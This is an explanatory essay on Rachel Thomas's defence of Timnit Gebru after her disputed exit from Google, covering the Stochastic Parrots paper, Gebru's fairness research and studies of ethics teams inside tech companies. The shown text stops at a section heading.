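# Rachel Thomas's public support for Timnit Gebru after Gebru left Google

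## How Timnit Gebru left Google, and who Rachel Thomas is

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell until 2 December 2020. Google employed the team to study the harms of AI, including those of its own products. Her employment ended in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Google said that Gebru had resigned, but she said that Google had fired her. Thousands of Google employees and outside supporters signed an open letter of protest. Rachel Thomas, who ran a university centre for data ethics, defended Gebru in a Twitter thread and in an essay for The Gradient, an online magazine about AI.

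Thomas earned a doctorate in mathematics from Duke University in 2010. She then worked as a quantitative analyst, as a data scientist and engineer at Uber, and as a teacher at the University of San Francisco, according to Swarthmore College's *Rachel Thomas '05 Among Top 20 Women Advancing A.I. Research*. She also co-founded fast.ai, which teaches practical machine learning online and whose main course has had over 200,000 students, according to ITIF's speaker profile *Rachel Thomas*. In August 2019 the university launched its Center for Applied Data Ethics with Thomas as director, and in *USF Launches New Center of Applied Data Ethics*, Thomas (2019) promised public seminars, a policy workshop, courses and fellowships. None of these biographies lists a job at Google, so Thomas judged the affair from outside, but she was hardly neutral. She had already criticized Google's YouTube in the launch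 announcement for promoting conspiracy theories, and the centre's first speaker was Deborah Raji, a researcher whom Gebru had invited to the first workshop of Black in AI, a network Gebru co-founded.

### From the draft to the dismissals

The fullest chronology is Simonite's (2021) Wired article, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. According to Simonite, Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, in September 2020 whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and the two decided to write about it together, with Mitchell, three other members of Gebru's team and one of Bender's graduate students. The subject was relevant to Google's business because the company's own large language model, BERT, already helped run its search engine. Gebru told Google's communications department about the project, as well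 as Jeff Dean, the company's head of research, who replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

On 7 October the authors sent the paper to publication review, the company's internal check of research papers before employees may submit them to a conference or journal. Vice reports that the company approved it a day later, and they submitted it.

Six weeks later, on 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, called Gebru into a video meeting and ordered her to either withdraw the paper or remove her own name and those of her Google colleagues by the 27th. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of the paper's supposed faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. He did so on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's notes, the anonymous reviewers complained that the paper treated topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture,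 but they proposed no specific edits. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply, in which she asked how she could revise the paper. The following Monday, Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

Gebru sent two emails on 1 December. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for later papers. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to see her team settled. She sent the other to an internal mailing list, Google Brain Women and Allies, and Platformer published it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. In it, Gebru urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was held accountable for the results. She wrote that about 14% of the organisation's hires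 that year were women, while Bengio had hired 39% women and had "zero incentive" to do so. She described the order to retract, without giving the paper's title, as "silencing marginalized voices", and suggested seeking pressure from outside the company.

Kacholia answered the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru was on a road trip in Texas and first heard the news from one of her staff, who wrote to ask whether she had resigned.

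Mitchell believed that sexism and racism had played a part. Sources inside Google told Simonite that she ran a script to collect notes she had kept in her work email on allegedly discriminatory incidents. Google suspended her on 20 January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, citing breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents. Her lawyers said the company had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

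Google also put its various "responsible AI" teams under one executive, Marian Croak. Dean apologised to staff for the handling of Gebru's exit but did not concede that it was a dismissal. The company began to count progress on workforce diversity in executives' performance reviews, and it would hire more human resources staff, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Gebru had wanted a more open publication review, but a Google source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Thomas wrote her defence of Gebru in December 2020, before any of this, so it has to be judged on what was public in the first weeks.

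### Resigned or fired

Google's version comes mainly from an email Dean sent to staff on 3 December, which Platformer also printed. Gebru's comes from her message to the mailing list and an interview with MIT Technology Review on 14 December.

| | Gebru's account | Google's account |
|---|---|---|
| End of the job | Google fired her | She resigned and the company accepted |
| Quality of the paper | It had 128 citations, and more than 30 researchers received it for comment | It "ignored too much relevant research" on energy efficiency and on reducing bias |
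| Time for review | She had told the public relations and policy staff of the plan before the writing began, and they raised no objection | Reviewers got one day's notice, and the rule was two weeks |
| Handling of the objections | She got no written criticism and no names, and no one would discuss the order | A cross-functional team reviewed the paper in the regular way and gave the authors its reasons |

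The documents make the first dispute clearer than the headlines suggested. Both sides agree, as Fortune (2020) noted, that the trouble began when Google asked for the paper to be withdrawn. They also describe Gebru's offer in nearly the same terms. Dean summarized it as an offer to leave Google and "work on an end date" if it refused her demands. The email with the conditions had not been published when Data Center Dynamics covered the case, but the two descriptions are so close that its exact wording matters little. Kacholia's reply makes clear that Google chose the day Gebru left.

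Whether Gebru resigned or was fired is still disputed. She had said she would leave later, on terms still to be discussed, but Google ended her employment immediately and brought up her conduct in the same message. That looks much more like a dismissal than a resignation. Gebru's statement, reported by VentureBeat, that she never offered to resign is also too categorical, since she had clearly raised the possibility of leaving. According to Vice, California law treats workers as fired if they announce a leaving date and the employer removes them immediately. The rule as Vice describes it does not quite fit Gebru's case, because she had named conditions but no date.

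The complaint about review time is partly right. Dean and Gebru's supporters agree that the paper had about a day in review. But Dean also concedes in his email that someone at Google then approved it, so it is odd to blame the authors for not waiting. Google employees later published figures from the internal system. According to Vice, they found that most approvals came just before a deadline and 41% came after it. Those figures come from Gebru's side of the dispute, but if they are correct, researchers routinely broke the two-week rule.

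MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* reported that the draft mentioned several efforts to make models smaller and cheaper and to measure their bias, but argued that these had not gone far enough. Saying the draft "ignored" such research therefore overstates the case, though Dean may well have been right that it left out particular recent studies. Bender said she was open to adding references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review.

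No published document shows who decided to stop the paper, or why, and Simonite could not establish either six months later. Gebru spoke of racism, sexism and censorship, while others suspected a turf war with ethics teams closer to Google's products. One employee said that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Google explained only its secrecy, saying that managers feared Gebru would spread their feedback around the company. Asked in December whether the paper was the real cause, Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she did not think the outcome was "just about this paper" and was still trying to work out what had happened.

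### The Stochastic Parrots paper

Bender, Gebru and colleagues published the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in March 2021 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They reviewed existing findings, without running new experiments, and asked whether language models had grown too big. In 2019, BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. Two years later, Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion parameters and learned from 745 gigabytes.

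They began with the emissions and expense of training large models. Emma Strubell and colleagues had earlier estimated that training one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That figure includes an automated search through many possible designs for the model. For a single training run of BERT, MIT Technology Review gives Strubell's estimate as 1,438 pounds, roughly two thirds of a tonne. Strubell's team also estimated that a gain of 0.1 points on a standard measure of translation quality could cost $150,000 in computing. Gebru and her co-authors were mainly concerned, however, with who is harmed and who benefits. They asked whether it was fair that people in the Maldives, a country threatened by rising seas, should suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi,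 the language spoken there.

Bender and colleagues also argued that even a very large sample of the internet does not represent everybody, because each step in collecting the training text leaves some people out. The developers of GPT-2, an earlier model from the company OpenAI, chose web pages by following links posted on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Harassment drives some people off such sites. One widely used collection filters out every page that contains any of about 400 forbidden words, most of them to do with sex, which also removes pages that gay and transgender people wrote for each other.

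An algorithmic audit, a systematic test of an automated system for errors, bias or other harm, finds only part of the bias a model picks up from its training text. Auditors must know in advance which groups to look at, and the software that scores text for toxicity tends to rate sentences as more toxic merely because they mention marginalised groups. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "documentation debt" for a body of text that nobody described when collecting it and that is now too large to describe. It recommends budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget covers. At the scale of the models then in use, this would have meant much smaller training sets.

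The third argument gave the paper its name. Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model strings together linguistic forms by probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning themselves, because people are used to finding a speaker's intention behind fluent sentences. This can do harm even when nobody intends it, as in 2017, when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". For deliberate misuse, they cited a demonstration that GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model of 2020, could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, an ability extremists might use to fill their recruiting forums.

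"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also made a stronger claim than the image in its title, that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models do well on comprehension tests. It cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from the test data and showed that models had been relying on them. It also argued that language joins form to meaning, while the training text contains only form.

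The experimental reason is weaker now, because it concerned models of BERT's generation. By 2026 language models do long stretches of skilled work in programming and mathematics that can't be explained by their exploiting clues in tests. The theoretical reason is harder to refute with performance alone, since it depends on what one calls understanding. The new abilities also don't settle whether the training text is biased, whether anyone has documented it, or who bears the burden.

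Google objected to an earlier draft, which appears to differ only modestly from the published paper. The published version has 158 references, up from 128, and adds Switch-C, which dates from 2021. Some sentences are milder. The draft quoted by VentureBeat called relying on data sets too large to document "inherently risky", where the published version has "we risk incurring documentation debt". Both versions include the warning about energy, the argument about documentation and the doubts about understanding.

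The list of authors changed more. Seven people wrote the paper, and Bender (2021) names them all in the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. The published version lists only four: Bender, Gebru, the graduate student Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", whose affiliation is given as "The Aether". It omits Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, all of Google. According to a note at the end, some authors' employer had required them to remove their names.

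## What Thomas said in December 2020

On 3 December 2020, the day after Gebru lost her job, Thomas posted a thread about it on Twitter. She praised Gebru's "moral courage" and called what Google had done "truly terrible". The rest of the thread was a reading list of Gebru's work.

Thomas took the same approach at greater length in an essay for The Gradient, *The Far-Reaching Impact of Dr. Timnit Gebru*, which the site's archive dates 9 December. She opened by claiming that few researchers make breakthroughs in even one field and that Gebru had made them in several. Near the start, she stated as fact that Google had fired Gebru and named four debates that followed, about industry censorship of unfavourable research, racial discrimination in tech, corporate diversity efforts, and flaws in how people frame AI ethics. She then set these aside to write about Gebru's research and returned to the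 dismissal only in her last paragraph.

### The research Thomas cites

The essay follows Gebru's career roughly in order. At Apple, Gebru designed circuits and signal-processing algorithms for products that included the first iPad. At Stanford, she did a doctorate in computer vision under Fei-Fei Li and led a project that used software to classify the 22 million cars in 50 million Google Street View images, then predicted a neighbourhood's income, race, education and voting from its cars. This early work has little to do with ethics, but it helps the defence by making it hard to treat Gebru as an outsider who criticises technology without knowing how to build it.

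The best-known item is an algorithmic audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that classify people in photographs as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs were of little use because lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one and 86% of another. Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries where women hold many of the seats. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. The table gives the share of faces each company's program misclassified.

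| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the sample but accounted for at least 61% of the mistakes made by each of the three programs. A customer who saw only the last column could miss this and think all three were good enough to use on anybody. Buolamwini and Gebru also considered whether the African parliaments had published worse photographs. They separately checked South Africa's portraits, which were about as sharp as the European ones and showed people of many skin types. The pattern was the same, and everyone Microsoft's program got wrong in those portraits was a darker-skinned woman.

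Thomas wrote that the error rates were highest for dark-skinned women, which is true of all three programs. She was less exact in calling it a study of facial recognition, because the programs sorted faces by gender and did not identify anyone. Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to future work. Thomas also wrote that lawmakers had cited the study in two federal bills, in state bills in New York and Massachusetts, and in Oakland's ban on facial recognition. Academic papers rarely reach the people who write laws. But because the study did not test identification, it only indirectly supports a ban on identifying people by their faces.

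Thomas gave her warmest praise to *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), which she called one of her "all-time favorite papers" and taught in her data ethics course. The paper takes its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. It proposes that people who build datasets for machine learning write something similar, and it supplies questions for them to answer, such as who paid for the data, how and from whom it was collected, and whether the people in it consented and can withdraw their consent. Gebru and her colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped the work of answering would make the builders think. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove a dataset sound.

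Thomas wrote of case studies from three industries (electronics, cars and drugs), but the January 2020 version of the paper has only electronics and medicine, so she may have had an earlier version in mind. She also presented the proposal as Gebru's, though seven people wrote the paper.

Thomas could have argued that the Stochastic Parrots paper, which Google stopped, continued work Gebru had been publishing openly under the company's name. This would have been a stronger defence than a general account of Gebru's achievements. Gebru already gave Google as her affiliation on the 2020 version of the datasheets paper. In that version, she and her co-authors asked dataset builders to estimate the energy their collection had used, and referred them to Strubell, whose emissions figures later appeared in the Stochastic Parrots paper. The later paper's call to document data before it grows too large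 to describe also follows from datasheets.

Gebru developed model cards with Mitchell and others, applying the idea of a datasheet to a trained model. A card describes how the developers built the model, what they assumed, and how it behaves for different groups of people. Thomas compared it to the nutrition label on food and noted that Google had released a prototype as well as the academic paper. This may be the most telling example for her purposes, since Google had itself promoted the work. She also described a paper by Eun Seo Jo and Gebru on what machine learning could learn from archives, which have enforceable codes of ethics and employ full-time curators to weigh the risks of collecting something.

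The last practical tool is a procedure for companies to check their own systems before release. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) observed that outside auditors can usually see only a system's outputs, often after it has hurt someone, while employees can inspect the training data and unfinished models. In their procedure, auditors begin with the company's declared principles. They then work out who and what is involved in the project, collect documents, including datasheets and model cards, run tests designed to make the system fail, and decide with the engineers what to do.

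The paper describes two projects at a "Company X". One is a photo booth that takes the picture when it detects a smile, and it could go ahead after retraining on more varied faces. The other is a model for detecting child abuse, where a false alarm might break up a family and a missed case might leave a child dead. Raji and colleagues thought the company might have to halt or cancel the abuse-detection project.

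Thomas credited this framework to "Raji and Gebru". It has nine authors, eight of whom worked at Google, and Gebru is listed fifth. Thomas gave Gebru the credit for joint work throughout the essay, which is understandable in a tribute but makes the work look more like one person's than it was.

### Black in AI and the FAccT conference

Thomas also credited Gebru with changing who takes part in AI research. In 2016, Gebru noticed only six Black people among about 8,500 attendees at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and later described herself as "literally panicking". She founded Black in AI with the computer scientist Rediet Abebe, and the next year, according to Thomas, over 500 Black researchers took part in its workshop at NeurIPS. Thomas called this a nearly 100-fold increase. The growth was large, but 500 is about 83 times six, and the comparison is loose because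 the first number is what Gebru herself saw at a whole conference and the second is participation in a dedicated workshop.

Visa problems then kept about half the organisation's speakers out of Canada for NeurIPS in 2018, although Gebru and other volunteers had started working on the applications more than five months ahead. Partly for that reason, Gebru persuaded the organisers of ICLR, another major conference, to hold their 2020 meeting in Ethiopia, but it moved online because of the pandemic.

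According to Thomas, Gebru was also one of seven founders of FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which grew out of a yearly workshop that had become too big. Thomas said the conference was worth creating because young academics need publications that count towards tenure, and without a respected conference they had no obvious place to publish this sort of work. Gender Shades appeared at the first meeting, in February 2018, and the audit framework in 2020. Stochastic Parrots was also published at FAccT.

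### How far a good record goes

Thomas made her argument almost in passing, when she remarked on the "positive, constructive, and practical nature" of Gebru's work and added that Gebru often makes tools for people in industry. She named no opponent, but the remark makes most sense as an answer to anyone who saw Gebru as a critic who only gets in the way. The argument works well against that crude view, since such a critic would hardly spend years on forms and procedures meant to help companies build better products.

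It is a weaker account of what Gebru wanted from the industry. Thomas herself quoted Gebru asking "whether a task should exist in the first place", and saying that even perfect facial recognition can be misused, as when Baltimore police matched pictures of protesters to their social media profiles. The audit framework can lead a company to cancel a product. The work is constructive, but there is no reason to expect a company to find it convenient, and even reasonable people could plausibly disagree over a paper about the models behind Google's search engine.

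The greater difficulty is that good researchers sometimes write poor papers. Answering Dean's complaint about gaps in this one required comparing the draft with the research he had in mind, which Thomas did not try to do. She never mentioned the paper or language models, although Kahn (2020) had quoted Dean's complaint in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*, published in Fortune on 4 December, and MIT Technology Review had described the draft the same day. Gebru's record makes it reasonable to expect specific written objections from anyone who wanted the paper withdrawn. It also makes it more likely that the paper was competent, but it can't show that the paper met Google's standard.

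It also cannot show who ended the employment. Thomas came closest to evidence on this in her final paragraph, where she wrote that Bengio, Gebru's manager, had not been informed and quoted him as being "stunned by what had happened". His surprise fits badly with an ordinary resignation, which a manager would normally hear about first. But it would also be expected if Kacholia had taken Gebru's conditions as notice and acted on them without telling him.

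In the same paragraph, Thomas said that at least four members of Gebru's team had called her the best manager they had ever had. Google's complaint about Gebru's conduct as a manager concerned one email, so the team members' praise doesn't settle whether that email was acceptable, but it counts against any suggestion that she was a bad manager in general.

In *Whistleblowing Stochastic Parrots*, Qiang later used the essay mainly for biographical details, citing it for Gebru's years at Apple and Stanford and relying on other sources for her conflict with Google. Qiang is not always reliable on that conflict, and wrongly connects the disputed paper with PaLM 2, a model Google had not yet released. Thomas (2025) left the essay out of *A Decade of Writing Stuff That People, To My Surprise, Actually Read*, where she picked out some of her most popular and influential posts. She may not rank the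 essay very high, but she was choosing among blog posts, so the omission may mean nothing.

### The closing requests and the open letter

Thomas ended by asking her readers to read, quote and cite Gebru's papers, and to put them on the syllabus if they teach. She asked those who worked at Google to "organize for collective action", and everyone to sign the open letter.

The request for citations is a little awkward because Thomas had opened the essay by offering the hundreds of citations to Gebru's papers as a sign of their quality, and citations given out of solidarity would make them weaker evidence of quality. Asking teachers to assign the work is easier to defend, since they can judge whether it suits the course. The appeal to Google's staff goes furthest, as it is the only place in the essay where Thomas called for pressure on the company from inside. She did not specify what the staff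 should demand.

The open letter did. According to Kahn, the signatories made three demands:

- Dean and the others who had decided to reject the paper should meet the Ethical AI team and explain how they reached the decision.
- Google should explain to the public what had happened.
- Google Research should make "an unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom".

The letter was much angrier than Thomas's essay. It said that Gebru had faced "defensiveness, racism, gaslighting, research censorship, and now a retaliatory firing" (quoted by the public radio station KUNC, 2020). It also said that nobody could take research integrity at Google for granted any longer, and that the firing had overturned people's understanding of "what kind of research Google will permit" (Paul, *Thousands of Google Employees Back Fired AI Researcher in Open Letter*).

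Thomas did not repeat these charges in her own words. She recommended the letter as a whole, so it is fair to count her as a supporter of its demands, but the detailed accusations came from the people who wrote it. She did not say in the essay whether she had signed it.

Thomas said 2,278 Google employees and 3,114 others had signed the letter by then. Those figures are plausible, since they fall between two reported counts. KUNC reported that on the evening of 3 December the letter had a little over 200 signatures from employees and about as many from outside Google. MIT Technology Review reported totals of over 2,600 and 4,300 by 15 December.

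A second letter, from Google's own AI ethics researchers, followed a week after the essay. The researchers asked for an apology to Gebru from Kacholia and Dean, racial literacy training for managers, and a public commitment to academic integrity (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020). They stated the principle more sharply than the first letter had, writing that their research must be able to contest "the company's short-term interests and immediate revenue ..." (quoted in Alphabet Workers, *Continued repercussions from Google's firing of Dr. Timnit Gebru*). Thomas could not have known of this letter when she wrote, so her request for signatures covers only the first.

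### Academic freedom in a company laboratory

Academic freedom is researchers' freedom to choose their questions and publish their findings without interference from whoever pays them. Thomas did not use the term in her essay. She came closest when she listed "industry censorship of unfavorable research" among the subjects she would not discuss, and she supported the principle only by directing readers to the letter.

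The obvious reply is that Gebru worked for a company. Axios' *Tech research becomes hazardous ground*, published two days before Thomas's essay, blamed mismatched expectations. It argued that companies should not be surprised when the ethicists they hire find problems, but that those ethicists "realistically can't expect" the freedom they would have at a university or a nonprofit. Cynthia Yeung, who had spent five years at Google, suggested to Axios that employers should explain the trade-off before anyone accepts a job: universities pay less but leave researchers free, while technology companies pay far more but may use a researcher's name for publicity and censor the research "arbitrarily".

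This is probably right as a description of how companies behave, but it is weaker as a reply to the open letter, whose signatories were asking Google to change its behaviour. Google had also not offered its researchers the bargain Yeung describes. Dean defended the company, in remarks Axios quoted, by saying it had "a strong track record of publishing work that challenges the status quo". A company can't reasonably claim credit for its researchers' independence and then answer complaints by pointing out that they are employees. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise a walkout of Google staff, told Axios that Google had fired Gebru for pushing too hard on the issues it had hired her to work on.

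The essay contained a good counterexample that Thomas did not point out. Gebru was a researcher at Microsoft when she published Gender Shades, and Microsoft's program was one of the three she and Buolamwini tested. Gender Shades names the company and reports that its program misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Google was not tested because it had no comparable program open to the public. The case shows that an employee of a large technology company could publish embarrassing results about her employer's product, so the limits on academic freedom at such companies are at least partly a matter of choice. However, one case doesn't prove that Microsoft would have allowed her to publish anything, and its program did perform best of the three.

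If managers can quietly stop papers they dislike, readers outside the company will see a body of research that looks too favourable, even if every published paper is accurate. Google employed a good share of the people studying large language models, and outsiders could not know which findings it had held back.

Moving the research to universities would only partly solve this. Axios cited a study that found more than half of the tenure-track professors at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. A company has less power over a professor it funds than over one it employs. It can't normally order her to withdraw a paper within eight days or cut off her email while she is on holiday. But it can decline to renew her grant, and a professor who expects that may choose a safer subject.

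## What Thomas has written about ethics work inside companies

Long before Gebru left Google, Thomas was suspicious of companies that advertised their good intentions. She began with diversity, arguing in *Diversity Washing Makes Things Worse* (2015) that shallow, showy diversity programmes do harm because they make people less willing to believe those who complain.

Her main evidence was a set of six experiments. In one, participants read a newspaper article about women suing the drug company Novartis for discrimination. Half of them saw an extra sentence saying that a magazine for working mothers had named Novartis one of the country's 100 best companies. Those readers were less likely to think the women had a valid case. In another, white participants read either an invented company's diversity statement or a mission statement that didn't mention diversity, and then an article about a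 Black employee suing the company. Those who read the diversity statement were more doubtful of the employee, even when promotion figures showed clear racial differences.

The equivalent in AI is ethics washing, a showy display of concern for ethics that changes little in practice. If the experiments' results carry over, a company's ethics team could do some harm merely by existing, since outsiders would take complaints about its products less seriously, though the experiments did not test this. But Brookings' *If not AI ethicists like Timnit Gebru*, a commentary published soon after the dismissal, observed that Gebru's position had lent credibility to Google's claims to be responsible.

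The 2015 post also contains a good reason to employ such people. Thomas cited the Harvard sociologist Frank Dobbin, whose team compared seven approaches to diversity at 708 companies. Diversity training was followed by a 7% fall in the proportion of Black women in management. The approaches that worked best made somebody responsible for the result, for example through a committee or a dedicated staff position. Dobbin said this was because everyone passes the work on when it is nobody's job. Thomas added that she was not arguing against diversity initiatives. In her later writing on AI ethics, she makes much the same distinction between work done for show and work that someone has the power to carry out.

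In 2018 Thomas wrote a three-part series challenging Google's promotion of AutoML, software that automatically searched for the best neural network design for each new task. Jeff Dean, who would defend Google against Gebru two years later, had suggested that a hundred times more computing power might replace human expertise. Thomas disputed this, arguing that most people could take a network somebody else had trained and adapt it to their own data, which needs far less computing. She added that the search itself could also use less computing. One Google design had taken the equivalent of 3,150 days on a single graphics processor, while a newer method reached the same accuracy on a standard image test in four days.

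Part of Thomas's explanation was that Google had more computing power than almost anyone, so it stood to gain commercially if people believed that computing power was what they lacked. She conceded that a financial motive did not make the claims false. She also warned that a company with an academic laboratory inside it may build products around interesting research without checking whether anybody needs them. Gebru made almost the opposite complaint, that the company's interests had too much influence over research.

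Thomas later recalled being nervous about contradicting both Google's chief executive and its head of AI. She wrote in 2025 that she had been right, because adapting existing networks had become routine while automated design searches had not. That is fair, but her broader view that innovation comes from constraint and not from scale has held up less well, since much of the later progress in language models came from making them bigger.

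In November 2020, while Gebru still worked at Google, Thomas posted Twitter threads on ethics washing and on why unequal power matters. These threads and her earlier posts therefore aren't comments on the dispute, but they show that she didn't take up these ideas in response to it.

### Ethics work judged by revenue

Thomas made her most specific complaint about ethics jobs in *Qualitative humanities research is crucial to AI*, an essay she wrote with Louisa Bartolo (Bartolo and Thomas, 2022). They argued that anyone who tries to measure something in AI soon faces questions that can't be answered with numbers. For example, testing a hiring program for racial bias means comparing its results for different races, but somebody has to decide what counts as a person's race, and a census record may disagree with a police officer's guess. They therefore wanted more social scientists in the field,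 and objected to job advertisements for AI ethicists that require a computer science degree.

They then applied the argument to how companies appraised their ethicists. Citing interviews with 26 practitioners, they wrote that employers judged fairness work by measures related to revenue, "in a stark misalignment of goals".

The interviews come from *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020). In late 2019, the researchers spoke to 26 people at 19 organisations, usually for an hour or more. They asked who was accountable for risks, what the organisation rewarded and what the interviewees would like to change. Eleven of the 26 did ethics work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. Their organisations most commonly acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Some interviewees used this by asking in meetings what would happen if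 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

Most interviewees had trouble showing what their work achieved. Rakova and colleagues reported that employers "most commonly" measured interviewees on delivering work that brought in revenue, but did not say how many of the 26 this covered. A few said their organisations had begun to assess the risks of their products properly and to reward people for raising them.

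Interviewees recommended one another, and 21 of the 26 lived in the United States. The researchers recorded only 11 of the conversations and relied on notes for the rest. More importantly for Gebru's case, they excluded anyone whose job was purely research, so the interviews are better evidence about people who work on products than about a research team like hers. Even so, interviewees said it helped to have publication rules that everyone follows consistently, which is close to what Gebru asked Google for.

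Measuring employees' work by revenue can penalize useful work, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a company plans to launch a job-applicant screening program at the start of a quarter and expects it to earn $1 million a month. An employee finds that the program wrongly rejects far more women than men, and that fixing it will take two months. If she says nothing, the program earns $3 million that quarter. If she reports the problem and the company fixes it, the program earns $1 million, so the revenue credited to her work falls by two thirds.

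Now suppose that launching the faulty program would have carried a 50% chance of a $6 million legal settlement the following year. The expected cost is $3 million, which cancels out what the early launch would have earned in the quarter. If later earnings are the same either way, the company is $1 million better off because she spoke up, even without counting the harm to the women who would have missed out on jobs. But her appraisal comes at the end of the quarter, and she can't show that she prevented a lawsuit.

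Some of Rakova's interviewees argued to their employers that dealing with a problem before launch is much cheaper than dealing with it after, but this is difficult to prove. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe an intern, whom they call James, at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He did not think he saw any such evidence while he was there.

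### What ethics workers said after Gebru left

Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on AI ethics. Like Rakova, they found that companies reward what they can count. They also found that companies hindered ethics work by putting launch dates first and reorganising often. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when there was little time left to change it. Staff lost the personal contacts they depended on when companies reorganised, and James had three bosses in three months.

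These contacts mattered because few ethics workers had the authority to stop a launch. One ethics worker avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult the fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an ethics team can be better known to the public than to the people whose products it is supposed to improve.

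Many of the interviewees cited Gebru as evidence of the risk that people from marginalised backgrounds take in this field. One man had left a company where he had started the ethics programme, because he expected to have to blow the whistle if something went wrong and saw nothing to protect him. He was white, and others thought the pressure was often worse for people who were not. Their fears suggest that the case made other ethics workers more aware of the risks of speaking up, though they are not evidence of why Google removed Gebru.

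The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear, since frightened employees may have stayed silent and contented ones may have had little reason to talk. Andrew Smart, one of the four authors, worked at Google Research and had written the internal audit framework with Raji, Gebru and others.

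Ali and colleagues thought "ethics washing" was too simple a description of companies' ethics work. Leaders often gave the work little support, but individuals sometimes persuaded a team to change a product. The results depended too much on which people were involved. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed another 26 professionals and likewise found them "highly agile and opportunistic".

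### The case for in-house teams

Brookings argued against leaving ethics work to outsiders, even if ethics staff have little power, because outsiders can rarely see enough. Raji and colleagues had made the same point. For example, researchers who want to know whether YouTube leads people towards extreme political videos can record what it recommends. But without the company's data, they cannot tell how someone's viewing history affects those recommendations or how often people follow them. They also cannot change the algorithm to see what would happen. When they publish their findings, the company usually replies that their method was flawed, without mentioning that a better study would need its help.

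Besides the data, employees may have access to senior executives and to models that most universities can't afford to train. Brookings cites Amazon, which scrapped a recruiting tool after failing to remove its bias against women. Brookings also discloses that Google and Facebook give it unrestricted donations, but the commentary criticizes both companies harshly, so the donations probably did not soften it much.

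Thomas accepted at least part of this argument. In their discussion of Google Search and YouTube, Bartolo and Thomas wrote that it is "frustratingly difficult" to judge the companies' methods from outside.

But access alone does not make a company accountable. A team that can see everything but publish nothing may help executives make better decisions without the public learning any more than before. Brookings admits that accountability is "hardly guaranteed". It notes that YouTube changed its algorithm to favour more authoritative sources, but that outsiders will probably never learn how it reached that decision. Private advice may also achieve little. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithmic auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

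Outsiders see less but can speak more freely, and Rakova's interviews suggest that employees find it easier to get something done when a company fears bad publicity. Ethics work inside and outside companies therefore seems complementary. An in-house team is most useful where it can publish, or where outsiders are already asking awkward questions.

Thomas doubts that in-house teams can do the job under the incentives most of them have now, but she does not reject them. She and Bartolo recommended the internal audit framework, which she had already praised in The Gradient, and singled out its advice to interview managers and engineers about what the measurements miss. They ended by asking readers what they could do within their own university or company to reward work across disciplines, and concluded that "carefully tailored institutional incentives and enablers matter". Their call for better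 incentives suggests that they see value in the work.

### Who can object

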